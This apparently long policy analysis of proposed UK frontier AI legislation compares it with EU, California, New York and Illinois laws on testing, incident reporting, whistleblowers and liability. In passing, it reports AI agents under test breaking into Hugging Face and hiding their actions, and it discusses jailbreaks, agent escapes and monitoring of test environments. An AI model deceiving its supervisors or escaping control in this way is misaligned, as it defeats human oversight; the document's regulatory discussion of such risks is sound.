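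The first of the ten gaps the committee identified is that the government has not defined which harms are unacceptable. Developers told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each applies its own threshold and judges whether its own models meet it. OpenAI applied its own standard when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and a competitor with identical test results could have released its model. The companies do not deny the dangers. Booth-Smith told the hearing that Anthropic's Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, and that models might do real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons, LBC reported.

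Anthropic has offered American legislators a draft bill with one possible threshold for blocking a model's release. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the US government could block a release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

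These figures set how bad the outcome must be, but the word "imminently" does not specify how likely it must be. If a model raised the yearly chance of a mass poisoning in Britain from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, most people would not call the attack imminent, but they might still think that a better model did not justify a tenfold increase in risk. That decision is for ministers, and AISI's role would be to tell them how the risk had changed and how sure it was of the estimate.

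The committee says that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. Current arrangements fall well short of this. When an MP asked in January whether AISI had early access to the newest models from four American developers, Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing. In September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet, then offered a date when MPs were away. If ministers are to base legal limits on AISI's evidence, the bill should make the institute publish as much of that evidence as security allows and answer questions from Parliament.

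### One model from training to withdrawal

Suppose an American company starts training a model called Kestrel, and the regulator designates it as high-risk because of what its predecessor could do.

Evaluators would need access to the model and the company's records, but the committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access today. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. At the start of October it dismissed three safety staff, one of whom said he feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give them wider access. Under the committee's bill, Kestrel's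 developer could not withdraw evaluators' access.

The developer would also have to substantiate its safety claims. If it reported that Kestrel refuses 99.9% of requests for help with nerve agents, an evaluator would check that figure with more devious prompts and consider what it means in practice. At that rate, someone who automated 5,000 attempts could expect about five answers. The regulator should probably choose the evaluator and charge the developer for the work, because an evaluator who depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

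The committee wants safeguards to apply during development, whereas the frontier bill that newspapers described in 2024 was about testing models. The committee bases its case on the summer's break-ins by agents still under test. The regulator might require Kestrel's developer to seal off its test environments, log what the agents do and have someone watch them, including when the company uses the unreleased model on its own code. If an agent escaped, the regulator could order a pause.

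A pause would be much easier to enforce in London than in Texas. If Kestrel's developer ignored the order, it would risk only the British market, which it might value less than the time lost to a pause. Google DeepMind, based in London, could fairly complain that the strictest part of the law fell on the one leading developer that Britain could easily reach.

Before release, the developer would submit evidence that Kestrel stayed within ministers' limits. If evaluators then found a jailbreak that made Kestrel explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the regulator could delay the release until the developer fixed it. Britain currently relies on companies' promises. OpenAI told MPs that it would urgently check any warning from the intelligence agencies or AISI, and could halt a model's training or release if it controlled the model. Anthropic said that it would withdraw a model if given convincing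 evidence of danger, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Each company would decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

The value of a power to halt AI training depends on the procedure for using it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticised the procedure in Anthropic's American draft. To halt training, the US Commerce Secretary would have to take a detailed case to a single federal court, establish an imminent risk and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Wiblin thought it unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible, and a developer has good reason to want a judge involved, since a mistaken order could cost it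 a lot of money. A British bill could let the regulator order a short pause immediately, but require it to justify the order to a tribunal within a fortnight. The tribunal would consider both the likelihood and the severity of the harm, so a small chance of a catastrophe could be enough.

Open-weight release needs a stricter test because, as the committee heard, some models are impossible to recall reliably once people have copied them widely. The regulator might let Kestrel's developer sell access through an API for six months, then publish the weights only if no serious problems had emerged. It could do little about a Chinese model already on the internet, beyond forbidding British companies to host it.

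After release, a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Making Kestrel answer faster would probably not count as material. Relaxing its refusals because chemists had complained would count, and so would an update that let it work unsupervised for a week. A change of use is harder for the developer to see, so if a government department began using Kestrel to decide benefit claims, the department should have to tell the regulator.

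If the new version did badly in the reassessment, the regulator could suspend it and leave the old one running. The regulator would also need powers over hosting companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic both told MPs that they do not always control their models when another firm hosts them. A suspension could cut off the boiler retailer's assistant without warning, so the regulator should give deployers notice whenever it is safe to do so.

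### Incident reports and whistleblowers

No British law requires Kestrel's developer to report incidents or near misses. OpenAI has been voluntarily reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected. The AI agents clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may put the reporting duty on the victims. The committee would put this duty on developers, and OpenAI accepts the principle.

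Before the hearing, the committee asked the companies about compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by AI systems and loss of human control, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. As with near misses, a reporting duty would need a threshold. For deception, it might cover any case in which a model hid what it had done from the people supervising it, whether or not anyone suffered harm.

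Some incidents will become known only if employees report them. The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. In London, many Google DeepMind staff had to sign a broad non-disparagement agreement as a condition of their jobs, according to *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian account of Washington Post reporting. One of them said the aim was to frighten people, even if the clause was unenforceable.

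Workers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had raised the problem in an open letter in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, as Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported.

British law protects workers somewhat better. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report a danger to anyone's health or safety even if no one has broken the law, and a contract term that tries to prevent such a report is void. So the agreement could not lawfully stop a DeepMind engineer in London from reporting that a model helped people to make weapons. It might still stop her from criticising the company's safety culture in general terms, and an engineer without a lawyer may not know which statements the law protects.

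The 1996 Act protects reports to listed official bodies more readily than reports to a newspaper, but there is no frontier AI regulator to list. It also seldom protects people who work abroad, as most of Kestrel's engineers would. A bill could name the new regulator as a place to report, and cover outside evaluators and contractors as well as staff. It could also stop developers from taking back whistleblowers' shares.

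OpenAI says that the three people it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and they say that this was a pretext. The dispute points to a harder problem, because an engineer who reports a danger may need confidential test results to prove it, and her contract requires her to keep them secret. A right to give the regulator confidential material would protect her without letting her pass it to a competitor.

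### Filling the liability gap

The committee wants a clear liability regime, routes to redress for individuals and clearer responsibility across the AI supply chain. This is the least detailed part of its plan. MPs who support it could still disagree about whether the boiler customer should be able to sue the developer. The speaker of New York's city council got no direct answer when she asked the same four firms on 5 October about legal liability for deaths or serious financial harm, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

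The committee's five suggested approaches to regulation also include a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Victims would not necessarily be able to sue for breach of that duty. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 puts general duties on employers, but an injured worker cannot sue for breach of them and has to prove negligence instead. If Parliament wanted victims to be able to sue for breach of the new duty, it would have to provide for that in the bill.

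**Strict liability for designated developers** would let the customer recover from Kestrel's developer without proving carelessness. The economist Steven Shavell set out the main argument for this rule in a 1980 article on strict liability and negligence. A company that is liable only for carelessness can take reasonable care and ignore the accidents that remain, so it has no reason to do less of the dangerous activity. If it pays for every accident, it will consider those accidents when it decides how widely to release a model. Gabriel Weil has argued that American courts should treat the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable.

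The objection to strict liability for developers is that other people also affect the risk. Shavell pointed out that strict liability gives victims less reason to limit their own risky activity, and the same worry applies to deployers. The boiler retailer chose to let a general model answer questions about gas, and it would have less reason to test the model if the developer always paid. The law on contribution deals with much of this problem, since a developer that had paid the customer could recover a share from a careless retailer. Developers might also raise prices or forbid gas advice in their terms. Parliament could avoid that by limiting strict liability to the dangers that led to the designation, such as cyberattacks and escapes. A hospital patient harmed by an escaped agent could then claim without proving fault, but the boiler customer would still have to prove it.

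**A presumption of fault** would be more modest. Suppose Kestrel's developer learned in testing that the model gave unsafe advice about gas, and broke a statutory duty to warn deployers. The court would presume that the developer had been careless unless it proved otherwise. Competition law already goes further. A court hearing a claim against a cartel must accept the Competition and Markets Authority's final decision that the companies broke the law, so the victims do not have to prove it themselves. The customer could rely on the frontier regulator's findings in the same way. The presumption would also have to cover the unsettled question of whether the developer owes her a duty of care, or her claim could fail before the court considered fault.

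Ragnar Löfstedt's 2011 review of health and safety law for the government shows why a presumption of fault might be unfair to developers. It criticised rules that made employers pay compensation even when they had done everything reasonable, and in 2013 Parliament largely removed workers' right to sue for breach of safety regulations. The presumption should apply only if the breached duty existed to prevent the kind of harm that happened, so a developer that filed a report two days late should not have to disprove fault for an unrelated explosion. The presumption would not help a customer hurt by a model whose developer had complied fully with its duties.

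**Duties that contracts cannot exclude** would mainly protect deployers. A&O Shearman reported that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects companies to share out liability for AI mainly through contracts. That favours whoever writes the contract. A bill could cancel any cap or indemnity to the extent that it shifted the cost of the developer's own breach of duty. In the boiler case, where the court made the developer responsible for 30%, the retailer would recover £33,000 instead of £6,000. In 2005 the Law Commissions recommended a related change, which would let businesses with nine or fewer staff challenge unfair standard terms, but Parliament has not adopted it.

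Developers would reply that businesses can protect their own interests, and that prices are low because liability is capped. But the extra cost need not be large. If the developer had 10,000 customers like the retailer and one such accident happened each year, its £33,000 share would come to £3.30 per customer. The cost would be much higher if one faulty update caused hundreds of accidents at once, which is a reason to allow a high overall limit on liability that insurers could price.

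**A safe harbour** would protect developers from some or all claims if they complied with the regulator's requirements. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a version in 2025 in which developers that chose to be certified by private bodies, under government supervision, would be protected from liability for their customers' misuse of their models. Britain might find such an arrangement useful, because it has few other ways to persuade an American company to cooperate with a British regulator.

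Shavell gave the classic argument against a full safe harbour in 1984. If compliance protects a company from being sued, it has no reason to do more than the rules require, and the regulator usually knows less about the risk than the company does. That gap is especially wide for AI because testing is young. A full safe harbour would also leave the retailer as the only defendant, so if the retailer was insolvent and uninsured, the customer would get nothing, however careless the developer had been. A weaker version would treat compliance as evidence of care, as courts already do to some extent, but not for a developer that had hidden test results.

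The table applies each option separately to the boiler case, where both companies were careless and the retailer has paid the customer £110,000.

| Option | What the customer must prove against the developer | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Duty of care, carelessness and causation | Recovers up to £6,000 |
| Strict liability for all harm | That the model caused the injury | No better off under the cap, but the customer may sue the developer instead |
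| Presumption of fault | A relevant breach of duty, and causation | Easier to show that the developer was at fault, but the cap still applies |
| No exclusion by contract | The same as now | Recovers £33,000 |
| Full safe harbour | Her claim fails if the developer complied | Recovers nothing |

A presumption of fault and a ban on contracting out would fit the committee's plan best, because both build on duties that the proposed regulator would already enforce. They would do little if everyone had been careful.

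### Reactions

OpenAI had called in September for mandatory rules on the largest developers, including independent assessments and conditions under which they should slow down or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative* noted that a company with billions of dollars can more easily afford expensive testing, so such rules might also strengthen OpenAI's position. The committee's plan reduces this risk because its duties would apply only to developers of designated systems, not to every start-up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed testing, auditing and independent evaluators in a November essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Industry support for regulation does not imply support for this bill, however. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic's American draft would also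 bar states from requiring companies to report incidents or submit to independent evaluation.

Ministers have been noncommittal. In a letter to Byrne before the hearing, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Twelve days after the committee reported, Burnham set out four guardrails for international agreement that overlap heavily with the committee's list. He wants people to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts to check them, and the public to be protected from misuse. But he proposed no legal duty. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Jonathan Reynolds then warned that Britain might lose access to developers' models if a law forced them to accept testing.

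The committee had tried to prevent this approach. It supports a global convention and wants ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months, but says that seeking international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The government normally replies to select committees within two months, so its formal reply is due by 18 January 2027.

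## EU and US laws on frontier models and AI harm

Jonathan Reynolds fears that Britain would lose access to frontier models if it passed a testing law, but the companies that train them already have to obey frontier AI laws elsewhere. The European Union has had binding rules for these companies since August 2025 and has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has also rewritten its product liability rules with AI in mind, while the three states have given injured people no new right to sue.

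### The EU's duties for every general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and the company that puts it on the EU market its "provider". The Act applies directly in every member state and covers providers wherever they are based. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The number of operations is a crude guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and officials can check it against the computers the developer used.

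Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of foundation models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and inform the firms that build on their models, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that releases a model and its weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform other firms, unless the model falls into the Act's higher tier.

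The duty to inform other firms would matter most to the boiler retailer. The developer must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for the retailer to build on it properly, including its intended tasks and how to integrate it. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to answer requests for this information within 14 days. A retailer that asked might learn that the developer advised against using the model for safety advice. But the duty concerns limitations in general, so the developer might not have to disclose every dangerous answer it had found in testing, which the human rights committee's proposal would probably require. If the developer refused to answer, the retailer could complain to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but could not claim money under the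 Act.

A company that changes a model can become a provider. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, this depends on how much the company modifies the model and how far it controls the result. The 2025 guidelines set the threshold at further training that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The retailer only wrote instructions for its assistant, so it would be well below that threshold.

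### The higher tier at 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failure or misuse could do large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach, for example if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it, and can change the threshold without a new Act. A British bill that fixed the threshold in statute would lack this flexibility, which matters because training methods are changing quickly.

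Providers in this tier must test their models, including by trying to defeat the safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the code of practice, a company has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Most of the big American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. Companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

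The EU AI Act does not require approval before a model goes on sale, and it excludes research, testing and development before release. A model that has never been on sale in the EU is normally outside the Act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer ran on a model still under test. A British bill that copied the European text would therefore not cover the kind of incident that led the business committee to ask for safeguards during development.

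### What the Commission has done with its powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from model providers, examine their models and order them to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine just for refusing a request for information, and can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

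So far the AI Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with the companies. According to guidance summarised by CADE, the Office expects these to intensify after August 2026, with formal powers for cases where cooperation fails. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider in the first four months. Its investigation into X over Grok, opened in January, is under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Ofcom is likewise investigating X as a social network.

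Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned budget and staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. The EU needs technical specialists like those at AISI, which lacks the EU's legal powers.

The other main part of the AI Act, its rules on high-risk systems for uses such as recruitment, is not yet in force. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They are the part of the Act closest to the human rights committee's bill, so British drafters will have no experience of them to learn from for at least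 another year. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

### The liability directive that the Commission dropped

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The Commission planned to deal with compensation separately, and in September 2022 it proposed two directives, which are EU laws that each member state must write into its own legislation. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing under national fault rules by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant had proved a relevant fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI's output.

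The proposal would have been useful to someone like the rejected job applicant, because it was not limited to physical injury. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it, saying it saw no prospect of agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. Many governments and companies thought the AI Act and the other directive were enough. The announcement came the same week that US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation at a summit in Paris, and critics accused the Commission of giving in to industry and American pressure. Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

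The withdrawal matters less to a British drafter than it might seem, because the text required claimants to prove fault. The customer would still have received nothing if the retailer had tested its assistant thoroughly.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The other directive, which replaces the EU's 1985 law on defective products, did become law. Britain based its 1987 Act on the 1985 law. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Claimants still don't have to prove fault. Member states may not set stricter or weaker rules unless the directive allows it, so claimants should have broadly the same rights across the EU.

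The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product however a company supplies it. This includes software that runs in the cloud and software that a business supplies free as part of its commercial activity. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If a manufacturer's product includes a defective component from another firm, such as software, the injured person can sue both companies for the whole loss.

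A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and any ability the product has to keep learning. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe. Under the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the text, a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if software or an update under its control caused it.

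Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets, and can require it in a form that a non-specialist can understand. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

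Even after disclosure, an AI system may be too complex for the claimant to prove what went wrong. She then only has to show that a defect probably existed, or that it probably caused the harm, and the court presumes the rest. She doesn't have to explain how the system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules are more generous to her than the Law Commission's provisional scheme for very difficult cases, under which she might recover only about half her loss.

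The rule on safety requirements could let victims use a regulator's findings as evidence, much as a presumption of fault would under the business committee's plan. But it applies only where a statute sets a safety requirement. The AI Act's duties to keep documents and publish summaries may not qualify, because they are not obviously aimed at preventing burns.

### The boiler claim under the directive

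If the retailer's assistant and the developer's model both reached the market after 9 December 2026 and the directive governed the customer's claim, she would sue the retailer as the assistant's manufacturer, because it built the assistant and put its own name on it.

The retailer's best argument would be that its assistant gave the customer information, which the directive excludes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The customer would reply that the assistant differs from a printed column because software produced the answer in response to her message, and the directive expressly covers AI systems. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the point. A British bill should settle it by stating that an answer from an AI system can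 make the system defective.

If the customer won that argument, she would have little trouble with the rest of her claim. People who own gas boilers can be expected to ask about gas faults, and the public is entitled to expect that a boiler company's assistant will not tell them to restart a leaking boiler. She would recover the full £110,000 for her burns and her home. The directive's ten-year limit would run from the date the assistant went on the market, so the age of the boiler would not matter.

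She would probably win even if the retailer had tested two thousand gas questions without a failure, although she would recover nothing in negligence under English law on those facts. The directive keeps the development risks defence, but that defence should not help the retailer because errors of this kind are a known risk.

The developer's liability would depend on whether the model itself was defective. The developer would argue that the assistant's design was at fault, because the retailer had no rule for passing gas questions to an engineer. The directive gives the maker of a component a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The customer would reply that the model had produced the dangerous sentence. If the court agreed with her, she could collect the full £110,000 from the developer, and the developer's contract with the retailer could not limit her claim.

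The retailer might not be able to pass on its share, however. The directive bars contract terms that reduce what an injured person can claim, but it leaves claims between companies largely to national law. It expressly allows the maker of a larger product to waive its right to recover from a small software firm. The retailer could argue that a large developer therefore cannot rely on a similar term. If that argument failed, the cap would still apply and the retailer would bear nearly the whole loss, even if it had been entirely careful. A UK bill that copied the directive without dealing with these contracts would disadvantage small deployers.

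The café would again recover nothing, because the directive excludes pure economic loss and covers only people, not companies. It also excludes discrimination, so the rejected job applicant would have no claim under it. A hospital patient harmed when a test agent escapes could fail too, because a manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service. The directive works best for products that customers are using, which frontier laws tend not to cover.

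A customer whose retailer has gone bankrupt might also be able to sue someone in the EU rather than a developer in California. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive makes its importer or its authorised representative in the EU liable as well. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and a court might treat that representative as liable too. A British bill could require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the UK, which would give regulators and victims a UK address for serving fines and claims. That would also help with the trouble Ofcom has had collecting money from overseas websites.

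The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its author supplied outside any business activity. If the retailer had built its assistant on such a model, the retailer, not the author, would be liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its other products, and the claimant would have good reason to argue that this is business activity.

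### Northern Ireland

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, but it should apply in Northern Ireland to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its text does not mention Northern Ireland. However, the Windsor Framework, the UK-EU agreement on Northern Ireland's trade, lists the 1985 directive among the EU laws that apply there, and a reference to a listed law includes any law that replaces it.

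The directive has to be implemented through domestic legislation, so the UK must amend Northern Ireland's version of the 1987 Act. Until the amendment is in force, a customer in Belfast could not sue a private company directly under the directive. She could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with it, but a chatbot is hard to classify as "goods". Once the amendment is in force, a customer burned in Belfast could claim from the retailer without proving fault, unlike one burned in Birmingham. A retailer that serves the whole UK would have to prepare for the stricter rule anyway, which weakens the argument that extending it to Great Britain would cost too much.

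### Computing power and revenue in California

American state law starts with catastrophes rather than ordinary accidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

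Under California's law, the total number of training operations includes any later training by the developer. A model first trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations would be in the EU's higher tier but outside California's law. If its developer used another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and California's law would apply.

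Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This threshold excludes small firms, but it also excludes a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and not yet sold anything. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law avoids this problem by covering developers of very large models with either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If a UK bill used a financial test, it would do better to copy this one.

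California requires its Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend that the legislature change them. Parliament could go further and let ministers update a threshold by regulations, though peers who objected to ministers' power over chatbots would want limits on this power too.

### What California makes developers publish

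California's law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. These figures determine which risks the framework must cover. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses similar figures to determine when a court can block a model.

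Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's Act has no clear equivalent for unreleased models, so this duty is one of the better provisions for a UK bill to borrow.

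The law does not set a safety standard. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Labour's plan to make the Seoul commitments binding would have had a similar problem. The business committee's proposal that ministers define unacceptable harm would address it.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures somebody. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators narrowed some categories in this way as the bill went through. A model's deception of its developer counts without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially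 greater risk of catastrophe.

This definition could miss cases like the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents hurt nobody. A regulator could try to treat the case as deception because the agents hid what they had done, but OpenAI could dispute whether the deception was aimed at its own controls and whether it showed a greater catastrophic risk. The clause would be a poor model for the duty to report near misses that Narayan has discussed.

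Only the state's Attorney General can pursue penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. The law's protection for whistleblowers is stronger, but it covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, and the legislature removed contractors. If such an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also provide a channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates on its investigation.

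### New York's office and Illinois's audits

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed was much stricter than the final law. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Legislators had already dropped an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

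The final Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the thresholds and much of the wording of California's law, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the Act and can make rules requiring more reports. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the boiler retailer would have no duty under the Act.

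Illinois brought back the audit requirement and became the first state to enact one when Governor JB Pritzker signed its frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

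The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether a model is safe. The developer also chooses the auditor, a weakness that a UK bill could avoid by letting the regulator choose.

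All three states let developers satisfy the incident reporting rules by complying with an equivalent federal law, if the state has approved one. New York requires copies of the federal reports at the same time, and Illinois will approve only a federal law that also requires audits. A British bill could similarly accept a report a company had already prepared for California or the EU, as long as the UK government received a copy as quickly. This would address some of the industry's complaints about inconsistent national rules.

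Any major frontier developer is in practice subject to these laws, because people in the three states can use its models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. British officials can therefore read the published frameworks without a UK law, but they have no right to see the confidential incident reports. The state laws may also not last. The lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in November 2026 that Congress had several proposals for federal rules, none of which had become law. Anthropic's draft would override some of the state rules.

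### Why the states give victims no new claim

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) expressly denies private individuals a right to sue over breaches of the RAISE Act, and Illinois law does the same. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and the money does not go to people the model has harmed. The only new private claim SB 53 creates is for employees whose company has punished them for speaking out.

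The states left existing law alone, so a victim can still sue in negligence or under product liability law. Published frameworks might help her show what a careful developer would have done. The incident reports are exempt from public records laws, however, so she would have to persuade a court to order their disclosure. New York's Act confirms that a developer can argue that someone else is responsible for the harm. The boiler customer would get little from any of these laws, since one explosion falls far short of their definition of a catastrophe.

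California had considered going further with Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. If a breach caused death, injury or damage to property, the Attorney General could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. Victims would still have depended on the Attorney General to act. The bill would also have cancelled contract terms that moved a developer's liability onto its customers.

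Technology companies opposed the bill's liability provisions, and its sponsors narrowed them before the final vote. Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated objection was to its focus on the largest models, whatever their use, and not to developer liability. He asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed their report. It kept the idea of a published safety plan and protection for whistleblowers, but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the damages, the ban on shifting liability and the audits. "Due care" appears only in the introductory findings, as something on which collective safety will partly depend.

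| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market; guideline figure of 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, information for firms that build on the model | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
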